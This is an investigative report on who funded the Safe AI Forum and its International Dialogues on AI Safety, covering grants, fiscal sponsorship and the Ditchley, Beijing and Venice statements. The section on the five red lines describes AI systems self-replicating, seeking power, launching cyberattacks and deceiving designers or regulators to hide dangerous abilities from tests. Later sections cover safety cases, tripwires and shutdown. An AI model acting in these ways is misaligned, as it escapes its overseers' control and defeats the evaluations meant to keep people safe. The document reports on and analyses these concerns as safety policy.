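# Who funded the Safe AI Forum and the International Dialogues on AI Safety

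## The first meeting at Ditchley Park and the money behind it, 2023

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings where senior AI scientists from China and the West agree on joint statements about extreme risks from AI. The Safe AI Forum (SAIF), which Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk co-founded in late 2023, runs them. Three funders appear in the public record: Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that advises Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna; Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, who gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF); and the Packard Foundation, which came in later.

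The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023, before SAIF existed. FAR AI, a US non-profit that works on AI safety, organised it. No published grant from any of these funders names the meeting, and the traceable funding for that year went to FAR AI as a whole.

### A meeting on the Pugwash model

The dialogues belong to a type of unofficial diplomacy known as track two: people from rival states meet to discuss matters between those states, and nobody there officially represents a government. As Guest, Aird and Heide explain in *International AI safety dialogues* (2023), participants can have close professional contacts in government but speak in a personal capacity. (If officials also attend, unofficially, it becomes track 1.5.)

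Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) likened the Ditchley meeting to the Pugwash Conferences, which from 1957 brought scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain together to talk about nuclear arms control. It described the meeting as groundwork for future cooperation on AI risk. Alexander Berger was Open Philanthropy's chief executive, so this is about as close to an official rationale as the public has.

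Soviet scientists at Pugwash had closer ties to their government than the Americans had to theirs, and Guest and colleagues expect a similar imbalance in unofficial dialogues with Chinese participants. One of their examples is the Beijing Academy of AI, a quasi-governmental body funded by the central and municipal governments. Its chairman, HongJiang Zhang, signed the Ditchley statement.

### From donor to project

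The organisation named in a grant announcement is often not the one that pays the grant. Open Philanthropy's staff assess applicants and recommend grants. "We're not a foundation," Berger wrote, and Moskovitz and Tuna keep the final say over their fortune. A legal body, such as the couple's own foundation, Good Ventures, then makes the payment. Grantable's *Far Ai Inc*, a compilation of US tax filings, lists $1.37 million from the Good Ventures Foundation to FAR AI between 2023 and 2025, which is less than Open Philanthropy recommended for FAR AI in 2023 alone. Unless the compilation is missing filings, other bodies paid part of the money. The two largest payers it lists are the National Philanthropic Trust, at $14.6 million, and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, at $10.8 million. Both hold charitable accounts for other people, and the filings do not show who was behind each payment.

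The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has a more elaborate procedure. It describes itself as a website for collecting and evaluating applications, with a changing group of independent assessors who make the recommendations. In the first half of 2023, six assessors each estimated how much good another dollar to each applicant would do at each level of funding. An algorithm then had them take turns allocating money according to those estimates. They debated the results and revised their estimates. The donors decided how much to trust each assessor and could adjust the final amounts by hand.

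The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists grants that donors intended to make, and warns that some might never happen for logistical reasons. The amounts can also be misleading. The headline figure for the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Heide was a research scholar at the time of the Ditchley meeting, is $116,000. But the Centre also had an advance award of $315,000, and under the rules of the round the larger sum replaced the smaller one. The donors therefore meant to give nearly three times the headline figure, but the SFF's cumulative list shows only the $116,000.

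A young project usually has no charity of its own, so an established charity receives and administers money on its behalf, an arrangement called fiscal sponsorship. According to FAR AI's *We are committed to transparency*, FAR AI operated as a sponsored project of the Players Philanthropy Fund for most of 2022 and incorporated in October of that year. It then became SAIF's fiscal sponsor. A full funding chain therefore runs from the donor, through an adviser, to a paying body, then to the sponsor and finally to the project.

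The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of grants has separate columns for the source of the money, the organisation and the receiving charity. Its 2024 entry for SAIF gives Jaan Tallinn as the source, Safe AI Forum as the organisation and FAR AI, Inc. as the receiving charity. A tax filing for the same grant would normally name only a payer and FAR AI, so it would not show that the money was for SAIF.

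### Advice from inside the project

The report by Guest, Aird and Heide came out on 31 October 2023, the same day as the Ditchley statement. Heide was the press contact for the meeting, signed its statement and later co-founded SAIF, so the report is best read as the view of people close to the project who wanted meetings like this to work. All three acknowledge that their evidence is thin. They had little experience of such dialogues, so they drew on a few historical cases, chiefly Pugwash, on handbooks for track-two practitioners, and on their own judgement. The handbooks mostly concern violent conflicts, often between groups inside one country, which are quite different from a meeting of machine-learning professors.

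They argue that the meetings are worth organising and funding because participants may take a better understanding of AI risk back to influential institutions, and because the contacts they make may help bring about formal cooperation, such as a treaty or a global regulator. American and Chinese developers might each hold back on safety measures because they assume the other side won't reciprocate. A public statement weakens that assumption in a way a private conversation can't, by showing that experts from both countries agree.

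Guest and colleagues also think a dialogue could do net harm. Talk of catastrophically powerful AI can make people more interested in gaining that power than in avoiding a catastrophe, a reaction they report seeing repeatedly among people in policy and research. Scientists who meet counterparts from a rival state may look disloyal at home and lose the influence that made them worth inviting. Technical discussion of safety may also spread know-how for building stronger systems. They propose fairly modest remedies: keeping to accident risks, avoiding military uses, agreeing not to share technical specifics, and inviting people from third countries so that the meeting looks less like a bilateral negotiation.

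Most of the practical advice is about trust. Meetings should follow the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Organisers should leave time for meals and excursions, provide interpreters or glossaries, and choose a neutral location such as Singapore or Switzerland.

They recommend that organisers use non-partisan funding, meaning money from foundations without a strong link to a political party or a reputation for being hawkish or dovish towards the other countries at the table. The Pugwash conferences seem to have lost credibility in the United States because much of their money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom many Americans regarded as biased towards communism. But neutrality depends partly on who is judging. Some critics found Pugwash too communist, others found it too anti-communist, and both groups kept away from its ideas.

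This test covers a donor's attitude to countries and parties but not its attitude to AI. Open Philanthropy had funded work on AI risk since 2015, and Berger acknowledged that some people thought it had undue influence over the debate. He replied that its grantees disagree deeply with one another and that it would welcome more funders. A Chinese official might consider such a donor neutral between Washington and Beijing, while a sceptic of existential risk might consider it biased on the question under discussion. The recommended practices also don't include publishing who paid, which would be the obvious safeguard after the Eaton affair.

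### Ditchley Park, October 2023

The meeting ran from 18 to 20 October 2023 and is now also called IDAIS-Oxford. Four scientists convened it: Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University. FAR AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* says that FAR AI organised and facilitated the event in partnership with the Ditchley Foundation and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research group at Berkeley. FAR AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* says that Heide and McGurk developed the event with FAR AI.

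The choice of host did not quite fit the advice on neutral ground, because Britain is an American ally and the Ditchley Foundation's stated purpose is the renewal of democratic societies, states and alliances. Still, four of the nineteen signatories were from Chinese institutions: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, HongJiang Zhang and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Most of the others were from universities and institutes in the United States, Canada and Britain. Two signatories, Heide and FAR AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, were from the organising side.

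The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) has the full statement, which the organisers released just ahead of the British government's AI Safety Summit. For a consensus text it asks for a lot:

- Governments should require registration of the creation, sale or use of any model above a set level of capability, and this extends to open-source copies and derivatives. They should also monitor large data centres and keep track of AI incidents.
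- Developers of frontier models should submit to independent audits of their security and safety, and should give the authorities their risk assessments along with predictions of how their systems will behave.
- Clear red lines should exist, and a system that crosses one should face immediate shutdown, along with every copy of it. Developers of the most advanced models would have to satisfy regulators, during training and again before release, that their systems will not cross them.
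- Leading developers should commit at least one third of their AI research and development to safety. Governments should fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance in at least the same proportion.

The statement does not specify the red lines. The spending demand is its most concrete item, and some signatories had a stake in that demand, since FAR AI is a non-profit that does safety research.

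The organisers published the text in English and Chinese, and the Chinese version is stronger. In the English version, the signatories believe that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The Chinese version uses 将 ("will") instead of "may". Developers "should" demonstrate safety to regulators in the English version, but "must" do so to obtain approval in the Chinese. Guest and colleagues had warned about this kind of shift in meaning between the two languages. Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone at Ditchley intended it.

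### Who paid for it

Berger came closest to claiming some credit when he wrote in March 2024 that Open Philanthropy's funding had played a "(sometimes modest) role" in several important developments of 2023. He included the first dialogue among the events to which its grantees had contributed, but did not say which grantees. FAR AI is the obvious candidate, since it was both a grantee and the main organiser, but his statement would be true even if Open Philanthropy had not funded the meeting itself.

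The organisers did not name a funder either, in the press release from the Center for Human-Compatible AI or in FAR AI's own announcement. FAR AI's year-end overview, *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), presents the dialogue as part of its work to build the field and includes a request for donations, but does not identify who paid for the Ditchley meeting.

That leaves the grant databases. These are the published recommendations for FAR AI from 2023:

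| Recommended by | Amount | Purpose | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $280,000 | FAR Labs, an office space in Berkeley | March 2023 |
| Open Philanthropy | $460,000 | General support | July 2023 |
| Open Philanthropy | $645,750 | Alignment research projects | Probably August 2023 |
| Open Philanthropy | $166,500 | Two-day alignment workshop before the NeurIPS conference | After August 2023 |
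| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $2,028,000 | General support | First half of 2023 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1,063,000 | FAR Labs | First half of 2023 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $464,000 | General support | Second half of 2023 |

Some of these dates come from cross-references, because Open Philanthropy usually mentions the previous grant when it announces a new one. Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)* (2024) dates the earlier general support to July 2023, and a later Good Ventures entry dates the first FAR Labs grant to March. The August date for the research projects is the least certain, because it rests on the workshop grant having followed "August 2023 support" and the research grant being the only one left that fits.

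The only event funding in the table is $166,500 towards a workshop in New Orleans that December, which drew about 140 machine-learning researchers. The table has no entry for Ditchley from either adviser.

If Open Philanthropy's money reached the meeting, it most likely did so as general support, which a charity may spend on anything within its mission. Two such grants predate the meeting, the $460,000 of July 2023 and $625,000 from December 2022, which appears in Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)* (2022), for a total of $1,085,000. Some of this may well have paid for flights and rooms at Ditchley. But if that is enough to say that Open Philanthropy funded the first dialogue, then so did the donors behind the SFF's recommendation of $2,028,000, which was also for general support and nearly twice as large.

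The records conflict on who those donors were. The SFF ran that round for two funders, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. The SFF's cumulative list credits the whole amount to Tallinn, but the Future of Life Institute's *FAR AI, Inc* (2023), published on 6 July 2023, records $1,858,000 in general support. The two figures differ by $170,000, exactly the advance FAR AI had already been awarded in that round, and under its rules the SFF deducts such advances from the final sum. The two entries therefore almost certainly describe the same money, with the institute as the main donor. Adding them together would count it twice, and crediting it all to Tallinn is probably wrong. The institute was one of the organiser's largest backers, and its president, Max Tegmark, was one of the nineteen people who signed the statement at Ditchley.

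FAR AI took in $7.65 million in contributions in 2023 and spent $2.8 million on all its research, office space, staff and events, according to Siviq, a site that republishes US tax filings. Its share of the Ditchley bill came out of that $2.8 million and was probably a small part of it. The partners may also have paid some of the cost, but neither the budget nor the split between the three organisations is public. The recommendations in the table come to about $5.1 million, which leaves roughly a third of the year's contributions without a named source. Some of that gap may reflect payments made in a different year from the announcement. The public version of the filing withholds donors' names, so it can't be used to explain the gap.

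Even with the donors' names, it would be hard to attribute the meeting to just one of them. FAR AI took in far more than it spent that year, and $5.3 million of its $6.8 million in year-end net assets had no donor restrictions. Open Philanthropy funded FAR AI, the organiser, but only FAR AI's internal accounts could show whether that money paid for the meeting. No published grant listed the dialogues separately until SAIF began to receive money under its own name.

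## Open Philanthropy's grants and the Beijing meeting, December 2023 to mid-2024

Open Philanthropy recommended the first published grants in SAIF's own name, two totalling $1,167,513, to support SAIF's "work on AI policy". Good Ventures lists the same grants in almost the same words, so the money very probably came from Moskovitz and Tuna. These grants are the closest link on public record between Open Philanthropy and the dialogues, although their description doesn't mention the dialogues.

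### What the grants were for

Open Philanthropy filed the grants under the title "Operating Expenses", which would normally mean running costs such as salaries, travel, rent and events. SAIF's main activity was the dialogues, and FAR AI's *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) still described it as best known for them more than a year later. The grants therefore almost certainly helped to pay for the dialogues. "AI policy" is a fair if loose label for meetings that end in recommendations to governments.

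The description doesn't give the split between the two grants or the period they cover. Over one year, $1,167,513 is a comfortable budget for a small team that runs international meetings, but over three years it comes to less than $400,000 a year. Open Philanthropy often states the period when a grant runs for several years, as it did for a two-year grant of $1,461,194 to the Simon Institute, a think tank. This is weak evidence that SAIF's grants cover a shorter period.

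The grants were probably made in December 2023, the date usually given, which comes from a secondary database. They can't be much older, because Heide and McGurk founded SAIF in late 2023. If that date is right, the money was available about three months before the Beijing meeting.

### Who received the money

The description also doesn't name the legal payee. FAR AI is the most likely candidate, because it was SAIF's fiscal sponsor from 2023 and didn't announce the end of that arrangement until May 2025. Its 2024 tax return, republished by Siviq, shows it paid McGurk $164,567 as "Fiscally Sponsored Project Director". FAR AI therefore handled at least some of SAIF's spending, but the return doesn't show who funded it.

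Grantable's compilation of the payers' own filings lists three payments from the Good Ventures Foundation to FAR AI: $49,500 in 2023 for a research prize, $645,750 in 2024 for alignment research, and $676,180 in 2025 for public knowledge of AI safety. None of them looks like the SAIF grants. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation is a more likely channel. It paid FAR AI $625,000 in 2022, exactly the amount that Open Philanthropy recommended for FAR AI in December of that year, so some of Open Philanthropy's money probably passed quickly through the community foundation to FAR AI.

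For 2023 the compilation lists a single figure from the same foundation, $4,187,013, with "Sciences" as its purpose. Most of the published grants to FAR AI that year were in round thousands, but this total is not. Subtracting the $1,167,513 for SAIF and the $166,500 that Open Philanthropy recommended for the New Orleans workshop leaves exactly $2,853,000. (The only other uneven sum among Open Philanthropy's 2023 recommendations for FAR AI is $645,750, which the Good Ventures Foundation seems to have paid directly.) The total is therefore consistent with both SAIF grants having gone through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation to FAR AI in 2023.

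The matching last digits support both FAR AI as the payee and the December 2023 date, though no document settles either. The match could still be a coincidence, because the foundation has many account holders and one uneven gift from somebody else could produce the same digits.

FAR AI's accounts for 2023 are consistent with the payment. It ended the year with $1,425,952 in assets that donors had restricted to particular purposes, which would normally include money held for a sponsored project. About $2.5 million of its contributions that year have no match in the published recommendations, and the SAIF grants would account for nearly half of that.

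SAIF does not appear in any of these filings. Open Philanthropy may also have paid in instalments and sent a late one directly to SAIF's own charity. The evidence strongly suggests that the money went through FAR AI, but the filings do not confirm it.

### The April 2024 grants to FAR AI

Open Philanthropy also recommended much larger grants to FAR AI itself in 2024, separate from the SAIF grants. Good Ventures records $2,160,000 over three years for general support, a figure updated in July 2025. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building* lists $1,800,000 over two years for FAR Futures, a programme of events and outreach meant to build and coordinate the fields of AI safety research and governance. Both grants date from April 2024. Good Ventures also lists $1,700,000 for FAR AI's office space in Berkeley.

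| Recipient | Amount | Period | Purpose | Open Philanthropy programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAIF | $1,167,513 (two grants) | Not stated | Work on AI policy | Potential risks from advanced AI |
| FAR AI | $2,160,000 | Three years | General support | Global catastrophic risks capacity building |
| FAR AI | $1,800,000 | Two years | FAR Futures | Global catastrophic risks capacity building |
| FAR AI | $1,700,000 | Three years | FAR Labs office space | Global catastrophic risks capacity building |

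The descriptions of the FAR AI grants don't mention the dialogues, and the grants fall under a different Open Philanthropy programme from the SAIF ones. Adding the two April grants to SAIF's total would give about $5.1 million, more than four times what Open Philanthropy recommended for SAIF by name.

FAR Futures is harder to judge, because a meeting of scientists and governance experts would fit its description well. But the April grants came a month after the Beijing meeting, so they are unlikely to have paid for it. They may have helped with later meetings, since SAIF drew on the expertise of FAR AI's staff.

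FAR AI's 2024 return gives a rough upper limit on what it spent on the dialogues. The return divides $7.5 million of programme spending between research, the Berkeley office, research grants, and events and workshops, with no separate line for SAIF. The dialogues fit best under events and workshops, which cost $1.96 million. *FAR.AI 2024 Year in Review* (2024) reports that the SAIF team ran two dialogues that year and that FAR AI held its largest alignment workshops so far, in Vienna and the Bay Area. The $1.96 million probably covered all of these. FAR AI's accounts would not include anything a Chinese partner paid directly in Beijing.

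### Beijing, March 2024

SAIF and its partner, the Beijing Academy of AI, held the second dialogue on 10 and 11 March 2024 at the Aman Summer Palace, a hotel in Beijing. The Academy is a state-funded institute whose chairman had signed the Ditchley statement. FAR AI's announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), identifies SAIF as a fiscally sponsored project but doesn't name any donor or explain how SAIF and the Academy divided the costs. If the Academy paid part of them, the meeting was funded by both Chinese public money and American philanthropic money.

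Bengio and Yao, who had attended the Ditchley meeting, came to Beijing, and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, joined them. FAR AI also lists HongJiang Zhang and Huang Tiejun, the Academy's founding and current chairmen, and two governance experts, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* names Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Yao as signatories of the statement.

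Silicon UK reported that Toby Ord, a senior research fellow at Oxford who attended, described "remarkable agreement" on AI safety and the red lines. His account is some evidence of agreement, but the organisers had invited people willing to discuss extreme risk.

On the first day, the participants compared research agendas and possible forms of regulation, and agreed on the statement. On the second, they met senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. They presented the red lines and discussed existential risk. FAR AI says the officials "expressed enthusiasm" but doesn't name them or their ministries.

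A news report excerpted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* treated the officials' presence as a sign of tacit official endorsement. That may be right, since a meeting in Beijing with a state-funded host would be unlikely to go ahead against the government's wishes. But the only account of the officials' reaction comes from the organising side, and the enthusiasm it describes doesn't commit a ministry to anything. FAR AI also says the officials came in after the scientists had agreed on the text, so the drafting itself was unofficial.

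The meeting departed from some of the advice Heide and his co-authors had published five months earlier. They had recommended a neutral location and an agenda limited to accident risks. SAIF instead met in Beijing, the capital of one of the two rival powers, and the statement covers weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Meeting there gave SAIF access to Chinese officials, which would have been much harder to arrange in Singapore or Switzerland.

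### The five red lines

At Ditchley the signatories had asked for red lines without specifying any. In Beijing they proposed five, which IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out as a first list for later dialogues to extend:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** A system must not have the ability to copy itself, or make itself better, unless people explicitly approve and also help. The line covers exact copies and also the creation of new systems of similar or greater ability. Read literally, approval isn't enough: a developer who tells a system to build its successor and then leaves it alone has allowed it to cross the line.
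- **Power seeking.** No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". The signatories don't define "unduly", and almost any capable agent acquires some resources in the course of a task, so a regulator would have to decide how much is too much.
- **Assisting weapon development.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. The main worry here is people who misuse a system that does what they ask.
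- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, autonomously, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. A system that only helps a human hacker seems to fall outside this line, however much damage the hacker does.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four lines. Lying to a customer doesn't count.

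The red line on deception helps keep the tests for the other red lines reliable. If a system can hide its abilities from its examiners, a clean result on replication or cyberattacks means very little.

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid abilities, so a model could breach them without ever having misbehaved, while the line on power seeking forbids actions. This matters for enforcement because a developer can test for an ability before release, but a tendency to seek power may appear only once the system has real opportunities. It is also hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, since a test that doesn't find it may have used the wrong method.

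### How the signatories wanted to enforce them

They first propose that each government immediately require registration of AI models and training runs above set thresholds of computing power or capability. The government would then know about the most advanced systems within its borders and have the means to stop the distribution or operation of dangerous ones. The Ditchley statement had already called for registration of models. The Beijing text extends this to training runs, so a government would not have to wait for a finished model.

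National regulators would then adopt requirements consistent with those of other countries. An international audit would check each country's rules against the global standard, and access to global markets would depend on passing. This would put pressure on governments, because lax rules would jeopardize their companies' foreign sales. The signatories also wanted multilateral institutions that could enforce the red lines, limit the spread of the most dangerous technology and share the benefits of AI widely.

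This is the most ambitious and vaguest part of the text. The signatories don't say who would run the audit, what the thresholds would be or which countries would close their markets first. The scheme would work only if the United States and China both let outsiders judge their domestic regulation and were willing to shut out each other's products.

The technical proposals are more modest. Researchers should turn the red lines into usable tests before any system is at meaningful risk of crossing them. That would take investment in red teaming, where testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and in automated evaluation under human oversight. Developers would carry the burden of proof and could meet it with rigorous experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

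The signatories also called for visiting-researcher programmes and more conferences on AI safety, and repeated the Ditchley demand that at least a third of AI research budgets go to safety. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the next dialogue, cites the five lines as an example of the limits that developers should have to show their systems will respect.

### The charge of undue influence

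On 27 March 2024, ten days after FAR AI announced the Beijing statement, Open Philanthropy published its reply to critics who thought it had too much influence over the AI debate. Berger didn't name the critics, but he attributed their criticism to the sudden rise in public and political interest in existential risk, which had made journalists curious, and sometimes sceptical, about who was paying for the work.

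His main defence was that Open Philanthropy's grantees disagreed with one another, citing two of their papers as examples. One found that language models could help people with little training develop new pathogens, while the other, from the research organisation RAND, found that current models did not increase the risk.

The two papers do disagree on a question that matters to policy, but both are about whether AI could contribute to a biological catastrophe. A critic who thinks catastrophes already take up too much of the debate would want to see funding for people who work on other problems, and Berger's example isn't evidence of that.

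Other parts of his review lend some support to the critics' premise. He wrote that he still saw little other philanthropic money for catastrophic AI risk, and that one large funder, the FTX Future Fund, had collapsed in 2022. He also believed that without Open Philanthropy's earlier work, fewer people with AI experience would have been able to help and policymakers would have been slower to act. If he is right, Open Philanthropy had a large influence, and the remaining dispute is over whether that influence was undue.

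Berger did not indicate that any critic had applied the charge to the dialogues. He mentioned only the Ditchley meeting, and did not connect it with the charge. The charge would have some merit if applied to the dialogues, because Open Philanthropy was the first funder to publish grants in SAIF's name, and SAIF runs the meetings at which scientists brief officials on what governments should do about AI.

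Nothing in the published grants suggests that Open Philanthropy chose the participants or helped write the text. Hinton, Bengio and Yao also had far more standing in the field than any funder could give them. If Open Philanthropy shaped the dialogues, it probably did so earlier, by deciding that meetings on extreme AI risk were worth paying staff to run.

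## Jaan Tallinn's grants, the Venice meeting and the separation from FAR AI, late 2024 to May 2025

In 2024 Jaan Tallinn became the second donor with published grants for SAIF's work. The SFF lists two grants totaling $1,080,000, slightly less than Open Philanthropy had recommended. It lists FAR AI as the receiving charity for the larger grant, of $580,000, and SAIF's own legal entity as the recipient of the other, of $500,000. The $500,000 grant is the first published grant to mention the dialogues by name. SAIF held its third dialogue in Venice in September 2024 and had completed its move out of FAR AI by May 2025.

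### Venice, September 2024

The Berggruen Institute, a think tank, was SAIF's partner for the third dialogue and hosted it at the Casa dei Tre Oci. According to a New York Times report republished in Portside's *Sunday Science*, the billionaire philanthropist Nicolas Berggruen owns the building. The institute's president, Dawn Nakagawa, took part and signed the statement.

If Berggruen or the institute provided the building for free, they helped fund the meeting, but no grant database would show it. FAR AI's announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), credits the institute as a partner but doesn't explain who paid for what. Open Philanthropy's grants are the most likely source of SAIF's share of the costs, since SAIF probably had that money already.

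The series' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, dates the meeting to 5–8 September, while FAR AI's announcement gives 6–8 September. Both describe a three-day event, so the 5th may have been the day people arrived.

The website lists 33 signatories for Venice, compared with about twenty for Ditchley. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the meeting again, and Hinton joined remotely. Eleven signatories had posts at Chinese institutions, and another, Fu Ying, was a former Chinese diplomat. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, also signed, as did Gleave and four SAIF staff members from the organising side.

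Two signatories came from Singapore. Kwok-Yan Lam runs its AI Safety Institute, and Ong Chen Hui is a senior official at its media and technology regulator. Including them fits the advice of Guest and colleagues to bring in people from third countries. If both already held those posts in September 2024, their presence also makes the Venice meeting closer to track 1.5 than to a purely unofficial meeting.

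The website also promises that SAIF takes no money from corporate AI labs, and the published grants are consistent with that. But lab employees can still take part. Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese company Zhipu AI, signed in Venice, and so did Sam Bowman of Anthropic. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, described the group as "disinterested scientists", which is a bit generous. (Nathan Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute and edits its magazine, so he isn't a disinterested observer either.)

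The scientists spent the first day on early-warning thresholds, AI safety institutes, verification and international governance, and these discussions became the basis of the statement. Robinson and a group of policymakers joined them on the second day, when the scientists presented the statement and discussed how to put it into practice. Robinson therefore probably endorsed a text that others had drafted.

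### The three proposals

The Beijing meeting had produced a list of red lines, and FAR AI describes the Venice meeting as an attempt to work out how to enforce them. The organisers released the resulting statement about a week after the Venice meeting. Its central claim is that AI safety is a global public good. In economics, a public good benefits people whether or not they paid for it, which gives everyone a reason to let others pay. The signatories wanted states to cooperate on safety, separately from their wider competition over AI.

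They first proposed emergency preparedness agreements. Gillian Hadfield, the legal scholar who had also been in Beijing, told the New York Times why they were needed, asking "who are you going to call?" if a model began to improve itself autonomously.

Under the proposal, each state would set up an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents on its territory. An international body would then bring these authorities together to agree on a minimum set of measures:

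- registration of models, and disclosure of information about them
- reporting of incidents
- tripwires, meaning warning signs agreed in advance that would set off a response
- contingency plans, including a global one for severe incidents

The same body would help develop and audit safety rules across countries, and could later set standards for verifying compliance. This partly fills a gap in the Beijing statement, which called for an international audit without identifying an auditor. The penalty is again loss of access to markets. The signatories still don't specify which states would act first, or what would happen if the United States or China stayed out.

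The safety assurance framework applies to developers. States and experts would set early-warning thresholds, which are capability levels at which a model may be nearing a red line. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing. Before deploying a model above them, the developer would have to submit a safety case, and states could require independent experts to approve it before any further training. IDAIS defines a safety case as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the system's design is safe.

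That is a much higher standard than passing a set of tests, which, as the signatories point out, give only a coarse picture of a model. A safety case has to give positive reasons for thinking the system is safe. It would also have to cover the company, including its incentives and who is accountable for what. Outside auditors would need enough access to staff, systems and records to check the developer's claims.

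The duties continue after release, because a deployed model may interact with users and other AI systems in ways that testing did not cover. The signatories suggest automatically checking that the assumptions behind the safety case still hold, and shutting the model down safely if someone runs it outside the conditions the case covers. They also suggest giving engineers a personal duty to the public, like the one doctors have.

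But the same statement says that the science needed to control advanced AI doesn't exist yet. If so, an honest developer could not write a convincing safety case for a sufficiently advanced model, and the framework would in practice stop its deployment until that science existed. Some signatories would presumably welcome that, but the text presents the framework as an extension of companies' existing voluntary commitments, which makes it sound much milder than it is.

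The proposal on verification research is meant to make the other two enforceable. The signatories call for privacy-preserving methods that would let a government check a developer's safety claims, ideally without obtaining the model or the company's trade secrets. A state would first use them to check a developer's test results and whether promised safeguards are in place. Later, states might use them to check one another's claims, including declarations of large training runs, though rival governments would need even stronger privacy protection. The statement mentions independent audits, software that records what a system did, and mechanisms built into AI chips.

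### Who should pay for verification

The signatories wanted a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds to support this research. They wrote that "a wide range of governments and philanthropists" should fund it to keep it independent. In a later passage, they wrote that corporations should help too. This is in tension with the goal of independence, since companies would help pay for the tools that regulators use to check them.

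The published text sets the target at "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development. Gardels printed what he presented as the full text of the three recommendations, and his version sets the target at a third. The Ditchley and Beijing statements had also demanded a third, so he was probably working from an earlier draft, before somebody weakened the target. His version also defines a safety case differently, requiring the developer to show a low probability of harm but not mentioning the need to convince the scientific community. It isn't public who asked for the changes or why.

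Tallinn, a donor to the dialogues, was already funding work on one of the methods that the statement's signatories asked philanthropists to support. The Survival and Flourishing Fund held a separate round in 2024 for flexible hardware-enabled governors, devices that would enforce rules on how people use AI chips. It lists about $2.7 million from Tallinn in that round, plus $900,000 for prototypes through another channel. This doesn't show that he influenced the statement, in which chips are only one of several examples.

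### How the SFF arrived at $580,000

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) used the same basic method as in 2023, which it calls the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". Assessors, whom the fund calls "recommenders", took turns allocating money according to their estimates of how much good it would do.

Suppose a recommender scores SAIF's first $100,000 at 10 and its second at 4, and scores another applicant's first $100,000 at 6. The recommender's money goes first to SAIF, then to the other applicant, and then to SAIF again. The "simulation" repeats this calculation many times with different levels of trust in each recommender.

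The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes a round with twelve recommenders and Tallinn as the only donor. Six recommenders worked on the Main Track, and three each on the smaller Freedom and Fairness tracks. The SFF also created an artificial thirteenth recommender by averaging the estimates of all twelve. An applicant's total was the sum of the amounts from the three tracks and from this averaged recommender.

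SAIF and FAR AI were separate applicants with the same receiving charity:

| | SAIF | FAR AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $545,000 | $313,000 |
| Freedom Track | $0 | $11,000 |
| Fairness Track | $0 | $21,000 |
| Averaged recommender | $36,000 | $37,000 |
| Published total | $580,000 | $383,000 |
| Advance already included in the total | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Receiving charity | FAR AI, Inc. | FAR AI, Inc. |

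SAIF's components add up to $581,000. The SFF attributes such differences to rounding, and FAR AI's total is off by the same amount in the other direction.

SAIF's total of $580,000 includes the $40,000 shown in brackets next to it. The $40,000 is a Speculation Grant, a faster award that a volunteer can make from a budget before the main round finishes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work* describes about twenty such volunteers with roughly $10 million between them. As in 2023, the SFF deducted such advances from the final sum, so SAIF was due another $540,000. The advance also guaranteed that recommenders in all three tracks could consider the application.

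The SFF recommended $580,000 for SAIF, about 3% of the round's $19.01 million and the sixth-largest sum among some eighty recipients. SAIF may have had one or two strong supporters rather than broad agreement among the recommenders. The S-Process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about, and nearly all of SAIF's money came from the Main Track. About twenty applicants got more than SAIF from the averaged recommender, which is a rough guide to general opinion. Three of the six Main Track recommenders, including the blogger Scott Alexander, agreed to be named, but the announcement doesn't break the sum down by person.

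The $383,000 for FAR AI's general support doesn't belong in SAIF's total. Adding up grants by receiving charity alone gives $963,000 for FAR AI, about two and a half times what the SFF recommended for FAR AI's own work.

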